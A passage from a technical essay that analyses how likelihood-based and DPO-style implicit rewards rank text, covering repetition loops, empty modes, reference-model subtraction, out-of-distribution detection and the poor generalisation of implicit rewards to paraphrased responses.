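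They also derive what happens when a method favours probable outputs more and more strongly. Raise every output's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescale, so that $p_\alpha(y|x) \propto p(y|x)^\alpha$. This distribution maximises the average log-likelihood plus $1/\alpha$ times the entropy. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the original model, as in the Gaussian example with both terms present, and as $\alpha$ grows it closes in on the mode. For any measurable feature $f$ of the output, such as correctness or the amount of repetition,

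$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y),\, \log p(y|x)\big)$$

Correctness therefore improves only if it covaries positively with log-likelihood among the answers to one prompt. Repetition also increases if it covaries positively with log-likelihood. The covariance changes with $\alpha$, so the first steps may help and later ones may do harm.

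### Why each repetition makes the next more probable

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how a loop builds up in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token at each repetition. More than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence occurred, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off, and they rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which makes it especially prone to loops.

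Only about 0.02% of sentences in the training text repeat the one before, so the effect is not simple imitation of that text. The effect also occurs in newer models. *Mismatch Matters* lengthened loops that student models had generated during distillation and found that the teacher, a Qwen3 model, became more certain of its next token as the number of repetitions grew.

A likely cause is that copying earlier text usually helps a model predict what comes next. For example, once an unusual name has appeared in an article, it will probably appear again. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text, do much of this copying. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Inside a loop, that token is always the next one in the loop.

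*Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared these heads with individual neurons that drive repetition in three small models and found that some of the heads and neurons are in the same layers. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons in the middle layers tend to detect the pattern and neurons in the top layers tend to copy it. It also describes a theory that models get stuck in loops when induction heads dominate the other heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that models also need induction heads to learn from examples in a prompt, so switching them off could impair that learning.

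Copying may not be the only mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that arose after ordinary sentences with the same loops started deliberately, by showing the model the repeated phrase twice. In the deliberate loops, the model's confidence started low and rose steeply, and some attention heads counteracted the repetition. In the natural loops, confidence was high from the start and many heads contributed a little. Two heads were active in both kinds of loop, but in the natural loops their activity peaked only at the second repetition, perhaps because by then there was a pattern to copy.

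A model's rising confidence that a loop will continue can also be correct. Suppose one document in a thousand is a single sentence repeated forever, and in all other documents a sentence repeats with probability 0.3. At first, the chance of a repeat is about 0.30. After six repeats, the text is more likely than not to be the endless document, and the chance of another repeat is about 0.70. After ten, it is over 0.99. Pipis and colleagues saw this pattern in a small model trained on paths through a graph. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

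### Adding up or averaging

Self-reinforcement makes it important whether log-likelihood is summed or averaged over tokens. For example, a prompt might have three candidate responses. The first is a 5-token answer with a negative log-likelihood of 0.7 nats per token. The second is a good 400-token answer with 0.5 nats per token. The third is a 2,000-token loop with 3 nats for each of the first 20 tokens and 0.01 nats for each token after that.

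| Response | Tokens | Summed log-likelihood (nats) | Average per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 | −3.5 | −0.70 |
| Good answer | 400 | −200 | −0.50 |
| Loop | 2,000 | −79.8 | −0.04 |

The sum ranks the short answer first and the good answer last, while the average ranks the loop first and the good answer second. The loop's loss per token starts at six times the good answer's, but its average is already better at 123 tokens and keeps improving as the loop continues. Rewarding a policy with the sum therefore encourages it to stop early, and using the average instead encourages it never to stop.

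Averaging corrected the length of the translations in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment. On a subset of the sentences, exact search for the best average scored 36.4 BLEU, close to the 37.0 that beam search scored with the plain sum. The exact search did not produce endless loops, but Stahlberg and Byrne had capped each translation at 1.2 times the length of the source sentence.

### Could a perfect model have a bad mode?

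Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a model without any error could have such a mode. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the training data contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty text. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$. The bad outputs come out on top when

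$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}, \quad\text{that is, when } \varepsilon > \frac{10}{2^{100}+10} \approx 7.9\times10^{-30}$$

If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output has a log-likelihood of −29.9 nats and each good abstract −69.3. Only one sample in a trillion would be bad, so sampling would almost never reveal the problem. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, each bad output would be more likely than each good translation only if bad outputs made up more than a third of the data. Open-ended tasks are therefore the most vulnerable, because the probability of a good answer is split among so many versions.

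Yoshida and colleagues tested this by using exact search to find the mode, the single most likely output, of models with up to 7 billion parameters. For LLaMA-7B, which is not instruction-tuned, the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions tuned on data that always contain a full response. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. In a translation model, empty modes became more common as the source sentence grew longer, even though the probability of an empty output fell. This fits the argument, since the probability of any one full translation must have fallen faster.

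When the most likely output was bad, a good one often had only a slightly lower log-likelihood. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the empty translation had a log-likelihood of −7.91 nats. The most likely translation of exactly 12 tokens had −9.60 and read "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." When the length was fixed, the most likely outputs were nearly always fluent, although the search took too much computation to go beyond 12 tokens.

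Maximising likelihood can remove some errors. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Only about one story in 38,000 would have no mistakes, but the most probable story would be one of these, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Maximising likelihood therefore suppresses errors that vary from text to text and favours errors that recur in the same form.

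Model error still contributes to loops. Pipis and colleagues found that a small student looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while the teacher whose reasoning it had learned from looped in 4%. A perfect copy would not loop so much more than the teacher. They suggest that some steps forward are hard to learn, while going back is easy. For example, if the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and starts again with probability 0.3, a student that can't tell the right step from four others splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each of the five 0.14. Starting again is then its most probable choice, so greedy decoding keeps starting again. A small model trained on such a task often looped this way, and its greedy accuracy was 5.48%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

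Better training should therefore reduce these loops, but it would not remove the bad modes that Yoshida and colleagues describe unless the training data contained almost no bad examples.

### Good answers that score low

The same sharing of probability penalises correct answers that can be phrased in many ways. Suppose a model gives the right answer a total probability of 80%, split evenly among 1,000 phrasings, and gives 5% to a wrong answer with only one phrasing. Each correct phrasing has a log-probability of −7.1 nats, compared with −3.0 for the wrong answer. The right answer is far more probable overall, but a reward that scores one phrasing at a time would be higher for the wrong one.

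Unusual wording lowers the score further. Holtzman and colleagues observed that human text regularly moves from predictable words to less probable, more informative ones. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable wording is often not what a person would write. If they are right, larger models trained the same way would not close the gap between probable wording and human wording.

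A minimum log-likelihood can still be useful for filtering out bad answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tried different log-probability cut-offs on answers to maths and reasoning questions. Accuracy rose quickly as the cut-off approached −2.5 and was flat from there to −1.0. The paper concludes that it is better to use probability to remove poor answers than to maximise it.

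Likelihood works better in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search with five candidates consistently gave better translations than sampling, even with large language models. A source sentence limits what a good translation can contain, and a beam of five searches only lightly for high-likelihood outputs. Still, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, describe likelihood as only weakly aligned with translation quality. They trained models to make likelihood correlate with quality, using about 2,000 source sentences per language pair and quality scores from a separate model. Translations improved, and average log-likelihood became a better guide to human judgements than some dedicated quality estimators. Training can therefore partly correct the mismatch, but it requires the separate quality model that a likelihood-derived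 reward was meant to avoid. Wu and colleagues also trained on plausible translations, so it is unclear how the model would score loops or empty outputs.

### Does perplexity reveal unfamiliar text?

If likelihoods were reliable far from the training data, a model should be less confident on unfamiliar material. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, using a model trained to summarise BBC articles. They measured the chance that an unfamiliar example would have a higher perplexity than a familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Perplexity scored 0.909 on informal stories from Reddit but only 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which means that the model was typically more confident on those articles than on BBC articles. One common failure on CNN articles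 was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase unrelated to the story.

Perplexity did worse still with a translation model, scoring 0.343 on computing texts, 0.359 on subtitles and 0.363 on medical texts. Subtitles tend to be short and simple, so the bias towards simple inputs may again explain some of this. Perplexity's best score on any unfamiliar set was 0.657, for translations of the Koran.

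Perplexity can also miss poor quality in a model's own output. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied four diffusion language models, which fill in or correct many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Perplexity under a separate language model tracked judgements of fluency well for three of them, but its correlation with fluency was close to zero for the fourth, LLaDA. For LLaDA, the share of distinct word pairs, which falls when text repeats itself, correlated at 0.93 with fluency. This suggests that much of LLaDA's bad text was repetitive and that perplexity failed to penalise the repetition.

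Ren and colleagues got much better results from the model's internal representations. They averaged the model's vectors for its output tokens and measured how far this average lay from the averages for the training data. Their score was this distance minus the corresponding distance for general web text. It detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an accuracy of 0.958 and the computing texts with 0.951. It failed on legal texts, at 0.355, possibly because these share much of their vocabulary with the training data. In most cases, though, the model's internal state distinguished familiar text from unfamiliar text when its token probabilities did not.

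## Does subtracting a reference model's likelihood fix the scores?

Several years before DPO, researchers subtracted one model's log-likelihood from another's to detect unfamiliar inputs. DPO's implicit reward is the same difference multiplied by β, so their tests give some idea of which anomalies it avoids.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 250-letter DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then used it to spot sequences from classes discovered later. When they compared one familiar and one unfamiliar sequence, log-likelihood identified the unfamiliar one only 62.6% of the time. The scores depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which can be similar in quite different bacteria.

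They then trained a second, "background" model on the same sequences with some letters replaced at random, which destroys the patterns particular to each class but leaves much of the overall composition. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood raised accuracy to 75.5%. The gains on images were larger. With PixelCNN++, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for telling digits from clothing, and from 9.5% to 93.0% for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. However, they used other unfamiliar datasets to choose how much noise to add, an advantage that plain log-likelihood did not have.

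For text, a suitable reference model often already exists. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on familiar text and compared it with the original Llama 2. Their score is the original model's likelihood divided by the fine-tuned model's, so the negative of its logarithm is an implicit reward with β = 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the table gives the chance that each score picks out the unfamiliar text.

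| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Log-likelihood | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Requests it does not support | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

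The score of 0.008 is mostly due to length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences, so their log-likelihoods are lower even under a model tuned on them. Subtracting the reference model's likelihood removed this problem completely but worsened detection of spam text messages.

### What the two models share

Ren and colleagues explain the improvement by dividing an input into background and meaningful parts. In text, the background might be common words such as "the" and "of". Let $B$ be the positions of the background tokens and $S$ the positions of the rest. The log-ratio is then

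$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t\in B}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})} + \sum_{t\in S}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, every term in the first sum is zero. Subtraction also cancels anything else that affects both models equally. An extra token lowers both log-likelihoods, a rare name is improbable under both models, and a loop becomes easy for both to predict.

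In the earlier example of a short answer, a good answer and a loop, the summed log-likelihoods were −3.5, −200 and −79.8 nats, so the good answer came last. If those are the tuned model's scores and the reference model's are −4, −215 and −80.3, subtracting the reference scores leaves 0.5, 15 and 0.5, and the good answer comes first.

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed this reversal in real text. They scored continuations of Wikipedia passages by subtracting a small language model's log-likelihood from a large one's. The large model alone gave repetitive text −0.79 nats per token and human text −3.20. After the subtraction, repetitive text scored 0.21 and human text 0.62. Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood can therefore correct the preference for repetitive text, at least for this pair of models.

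Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general argument. Rearranging the formula behind VIPER gives the average log-likelihood under a model $\pi$ for texts from any distribution $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log \pi(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) - H(Q)$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits $Q$. The second depends only on how varied $Q$ is, so uniform material gets a high average even when the fit is poor. Suppose good answers to a prompt have an entropy of 190 nats and a divergence of 10 from the model, while a family of near-identical loops has an entropy of 2 and a divergence of 78. The loops fit far worse, but they average −80 nats and the good answers −200. Subtracting a reference model removes the entropy:

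$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The subtraction leaves only how much better the tuned model fits $Q$ than the reference model does. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) supports the role of entropy with an experiment on Glow. Log-likelihood alone distinguished sets of pure-noise images from the training photographs more reliably when the noise was more widely spread. But the entropy cancels only on average over a distribution, whereas a reward scores individual responses.

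### The second model has to know about loops

Subtraction removes only what the second model can itself predict. Linguists use a score called SLOR to compare a model's log-likelihoods with people's judgements of whether a sentence sounds natural. As *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes it, SLOR subtracts the log-probability that a sentence would have from its word frequencies alone, then divides by length:

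$$\mathrm{SLOR} = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $P_m$ is the language model and $P_u$ the word-frequency model. The formula corrects for rare words and long sentences, but it would give loops very high scores. A word-frequency model doesn't account for repetition, so it might give each word of a loop −7 nats no matter how many times the loop has repeated. Once the language model gives the same words −0.01 nats, each one scores 6.99.

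A file compressor, which replaces the second model in Serrà's correction for images, has the opposite property. Serrà and colleagues note that a compressor needs no extra training, whereas Ren's method needs a background model for each kind of data. With PixelCNN++ on house numbers, their correction scored 0.929 and Ren's scored 0.930. Since such different second models give nearly the same result, the second model may mainly need to recognise simple images as simple. On text, many compressors store a repeated passage as a short instruction to copy, so subtracting the compressed size would remove most of a loop's advantage.

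A more general model of the same type can also serve as the second model. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) trained one on 80 million varied images. The reference model in DPO is closer to this than to a compressor, because it has learned from a wide range of text and predicts loops well. *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes that when the reference model has not been released, evaluators set $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to 1, which leaves only the tuned model's log-likelihood, with no correction.

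### When the errors differ

The errors cancel exactly only if both models make the same ones, and small mismatches per token can add up over a long text. In the example above, the tuned model assigns each of the loop's last 1,980 tokens a log-probability of −0.01 nats, or a probability of about 0.99. If the reference model assigns them −0.02 nats, or about 0.98, and matches the tuned model on the rest, the loop's log-ratio is 19.8 nats, higher than the good answer's 15.

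Contrastive decoding avoids this because the model it subtracts is much smaller and falls into loops more easily, so loops tend to lose points. When Li and colleagues used the same model on both sides, the output was highly repetitive, and when they subtracted the larger model from the smaller one, the text was also worse. In an implicit reward, the two models are usually the same size, so whether loops gain or lose points depends on how tuning changed the model's tendency to repeat itself.

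If the models agree closely, as *Mismatch Matters* found for a teacher and student deep in a loop, the log-ratio is near zero, so the loop is not penalized. A loop with a reward of zero would rank above an ordinary response that tuning made less probable, because that response has a negative reward.

Subtraction also cancels much of the evidence from errors that both models score as unlikely, which is probably why it did worse than plain log-likelihood on spam text messages. Senders of spam often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and both the fine-tuned Llama 2 and the original give misspellings low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to their assumption that unfamiliar text would be natural language. Detection became almost perfect when they fine-tuned the second model on spam, but this required examples of the bad text. A reward with the same weakness might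 fail to penalise gibberish that raw log-likelihood would have scored very low.

### Rare tokens and large ratios

A log-ratio depends on the relative difference between two probabilities, so it can be large even when both are negligible. If the tuned model gives a token a probability of $10^{-7}$ and the reference model gives it $10^{-9}$, the token adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the log-ratio. With β = 0.1, that is a reward of 0.46 for a token neither model is likely to write. Ordinary training does little to correct such differences, because this token adds only $10^{-7} \times 4.6$ nats, less than a millionth of a nat, to the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference model.

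Li, Holtzman and colleagues found a more extreme case in a passage about a person's birth. Their large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ and their small model gave it $8\times10^{-14}$. The resulting log-ratio of 10.6 was the highest of any token, well above the correct continuation, "1961". Easy tokens have the opposite problem and score too low. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so correctly completing "unicorn" scored only 0.0006 nats.

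They therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. Without this filter, maximising the log-ratio produced something close to random text, with no repeated word sequences, rather than the loops that come from maximising raw log-likelihood. The text's MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and its perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts one model's predictions under two prompts, still uses the same filter to keep out nonsensical tokens.

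Li and colleagues searched directly for high log-ratios, whereas a policy in training learns only from tokens that it samples or that appear in its training data. Rare tokens are still sampled often enough to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability of at most 0.01 made up 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Most of these would be far more probable than $10^{-7}$, but even tokens that rare can add up because a vocabulary is large. If 100,000 tokens each had a probability of $10^{-7}$, the model would pick one of them about once every 100 steps.

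A technical problem in reinforcement learning makes it possible to see the errors in isolation. Developers often generate text with one program and compute updates with another. Both programs run the same model, so every log-ratio between them should be zero, but differences in rounding make their probabilities disagree. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, analyse what happens when the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, each shift by at most $\epsilon$. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to the token's own logit, and minus the probability of the other token with respect to each of the other logits. Those other probabilities also add up to $1-p$, so for small errors

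$$|\Delta \log p| \le 2\epsilon(1-p)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the log-probability of a token with probability 0.99 can shift by at most 0.001 nats, while that of a very unlikely token can shift by almost 0.1 nats.

In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for the same tokens, and their measurements fit this pattern. The typical disagreement changed by less than a factor of two, whether the model was nearly certain of a token or very unsure. If the log-odds disagree by 1, the two probabilities differ by only about 2% when the token's probability is 0.99, but by a factor of about 2.7 when it is 0.01. Tuned and reference models have different weights, so their logits can differ by much more than rounding errors would cause.

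These errors do not simply average out over a long response. Li, Xu and colleagues show that when a model samples a rare token, it has probably overestimated that token's probability, because overestimated tokens get sampled more often. The same selection should occur when a policy's own log-probabilities help score the text it writes, so its errors on rare tokens would tend to raise the log-ratio.

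Raw log-likelihood at least has a ceiling of zero. An implicit reward has no lower limit, because it falls towards minus infinity as the tuned model's probability approaches zero. Its upper limit depends on the response:

$$r(x,y) \le -\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

The reward would reach this limit if the tuned model were certain to write the response. With β = 0.1, a good answer that scores −215 nats under the reference model can receive at most 21.5. A string of 500 random tokens at −12 nats each could receive up to 600. The least plausible text can therefore receive the highest reward, but only if tuning has raised its probability. At the negative extreme, *Mismatch Matters* reports that the 1% of tokens with the most negative log-ratios contributed nearly half of the total gradient in one distillation run.

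### Belonging to a domain is not the same as being good

Even without numerical errors, a detector's log-ratio measures something other than quality. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on legal documents, whose log-ratio shows whether a new document is legal. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the original model's distribution consists of legal documents, and the tuned model $\pi$ has learned exactly that part. Bayes' rule then gives

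$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{P(\text{legal}\mid y)}{w}$$

If one document in a thousand is legal, any text that is certainly legal has a log-ratio of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats. A well-drafted contract and a badly drafted one therefore get the same score if both are unmistakably contracts.

Real models do not match this ideal exactly, and their log-ratios also reflect how typical an example is. In Ren's clothing data, plain shirts and bags had the highest log-ratios. Striped dresses and sandals with high straps had some of the lowest, although nothing was wrong with the dresses, which were just unusual.

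Preference training aims at quality more directly, because its data contain better and worse responses to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues show that the resulting reward can rank good responses above bad ones even when the tuned model can't produce a good one. They trained a small model on pairs of routes through graphs, where the preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start. On new graphs, the model's implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct route. They also prove that the reward can separate all right answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 148, so right answers that started with a total probability of $10^{-12}$ would end with at most about $1.5\times10^{-10}$.

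The new routes in that test were of the same kind as the training data. A high log-ratio means only that tuning made a text more probable, and tuning also changes tone, format and favourite phrases. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) uses the log-ratio between an instruction-tuned model and its base model to detect machine-written text. If that works, the same score could rank a good human essay below a mediocre chatbot one.

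A tuned model's own text also has a built-in advantage. The log-ratio, averaged over the tuned model's responses to a prompt, equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is never negative, however bad the responses are, and it grows with how much tuning changed the model's behaviour on that prompt. That change can be for the worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model tuned on maths problems whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated a percentage of states and answered 30.

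They also tested the log-ratio of a tuned model's answer given the question, which has the same form as an implicit reward. For the maths model, it distinguished everyday practical questions from maths problems with an accuracy of 0.988. For a model tuned on law, the accuracy was 0.0045, meaning that answers to practical questions almost always had higher log-ratios than answers to legal ones. This does not prove that the law model would misrank two answers to the same question, because implicit rewards for different prompts do not share a scale, but its log-ratio clearly did not measure how familiar the question was.

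## How well do implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses?

The detection tests measured whether a log-ratio could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. A training reward must instead give the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. The usual comparison is between an implicit reward and an explicit reward model trained on the same response pairs. When both start from the same language model and use the same loss, they differ only in how they compute the score.

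Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using instruction-tuned models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one preference dataset, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about level, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%.

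They also changed the prompts and the responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept the prompts from the chat dataset UltraFeedback but had two versions of Llama 3 write the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests. Across all five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most, which is too small a drop to call a breakdown.

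### Why an implicit reward depends on wording

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues analyzed how one training step changes the rewards of other responses. A language model turns text into a vector called a hidden representation, then uses an output matrix to turn that vector into a probability for each possible next token. An explicit reward model replaces the matrix with a layer that outputs a single number. To simplify the mathematics, the researchers assumed that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed.

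Write $h(y)$ for the hidden representation of a prompt together with a response $y$. When an explicit model trains on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the reward of some other response $\bar y$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y^+) - h(y^-)\rangle$$

The reward for $\bar y$ rises if its hidden representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Hidden representations tend to capture meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred response usually rises too, even if the two share no words.

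For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in a training response. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. Let $a$ be the token in $\bar y$ and $p$ the model's next-token distribution at that point, and let $b$ and $q$ be the same for the training response. The coefficient is

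$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is one if the tokens match and zero otherwise. Suppose both distributions give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "no" 0.1, and the preferred training response is "yes". If the other response is also "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and its reward goes up. If it is "certainly", the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and its reward goes down. The two words mean the same thing here, but they compete for the same probability. The contributions from a rejected response have the opposite sign, so training against "no" can raise the reward of "nope".

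Razin and colleagues also prove a result for an extreme case in which hidden representations are fixed, each training response is one token, the learning rate is small enough, and both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly. The implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that never occurred as training responses, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually ranks such a pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear separator of the training representations would.

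Each training step changes only two rows of the output matrix, those for the preferred and rejected tokens. The relative probabilities of two unseen tokens therefore stay the same, so their log-ratios are equal and every such pair is a tie. Real responses consist mostly of tokens that occurred somewhere in training, so the theorem does not imply that implicit rewards will do no better than guessing in practice.

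### New wording

In a small experiment, implicit rewards ranked paraphrased responses worse than guessing would. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreement on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses were sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were like "My judgement: no". Implicit and explicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. The researchers then tested paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the accuracy of implicit rewards was 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

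An accuracy near zero means the implicit reward ranked the responses almost exactly backwards. The choice of sentences may partly explain this. Both of the preferred paraphrases begin with "My", and so do two of the four rejected training responses, so training had probably made that opening less likely. Wording would still have caused the failure, but different paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 0.5.

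The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths problems with right and wrong solutions. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations of the chat responses. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and judged 39 faithful. The table shows accuracy averaged over models and test sets.

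| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | New subject (maths, code) | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | New wording (other maths problems) | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | New subject (chat, code) | 0.505 | 0.517 |

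The explicit model ranked paraphrased chat responses more accurately than the implicit reward in all 18 comparisons (six models, each trained three times). The implicit reward's accuracy on these pairs was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With models trained on maths, its accuracy was 0.515 on maths problems from another benchmark, RewardBench, where the explicit models were almost perfect.

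The explicit models were also clearly ahead on ordinary chat pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found no difference. Razin and colleagues suggest that even new pairs from the same dataset involve a mild change of wording, though their content resembles that of the training pairs. The amount of data may matter too. Both kinds of reward fitted the training set almost perfectly after five passes over only 2,000 pairs, and with so few pairs, a reward that relies on particular tokens would have been trained on fewer of the possible wordings.

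### New subjects

The chat-trained rewards gave the opposite result on maths and code. On code, the implicit reward scored 0.830 and the explicit model 0.754. On RewardBench's maths problems, the implicit reward scored 0.737 and the explicit model 0.513, which is barely better than guessing. On RewardMATH they were almost equal, at 0.593 and 0.594. After maths training, the implicit reward again did better on code (0.740 to 0.604), while both kinds scored below 0.5 on chat.

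The implicit reward handled code better than paraphrased chat responses, even though most people would consider code further from chat. This is strong evidence that implicit rewards do not simply get worse with distance from the training data. Lin and colleagues' results do not contradict this, since their prompts changed only from one kind of summary to another, and they left code and reasoning to future work.

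Nobody has explained the advantage on new subjects, and Razin and colleagues leave it as an open question. The RewardBench maths results are especially odd. Training on maths instead of chat raised the explicit model's accuracy there from 0.513 to 0.988 but lowered the implicit reward's from 0.737 to 0.515. Training on one set of maths solutions helped the implicit reward little with another set, and less than training on general chat did.

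### What the cause is not

Removing the reference model, the concern of the previous section, changed little. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues trained a version of the implicit reward that used only the tuned model's log-likelihood, and it had the same weakness on new wording and the same strength on new subjects. The difference between the implicit and explicit reward models also remained when the explicit model's hidden representations were averaged over all the tokens of a response instead of taken only from the last one.

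They also tested a reward that comes from prompting the language model to judge whether an answer is correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. This reward is also derived from likelihoods, but it behaved like the explicit model. Trained on chat, it scored 0.666 on new wording and 0.616 on new subjects. Trained on maths, it scored 0.918 on the RewardBench problems where the implicit reward had done about as well as chance. Using token probabilities is therefore not enough to cause the weakness. It appears when the reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's own tokens, because every alternative wording then competes with the response for probability.

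### Is writing harder to learn than judging?

Another explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. An implicit reward comes from a model that is also learning to write the preferred responses, so it may have to learn the harder task to do the easier one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, pointing out that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, an explicit reward model can learn that rule directly. A policy must instead learn how good the continuations after each possible next token are likely to be, which is usually a more complicated function.

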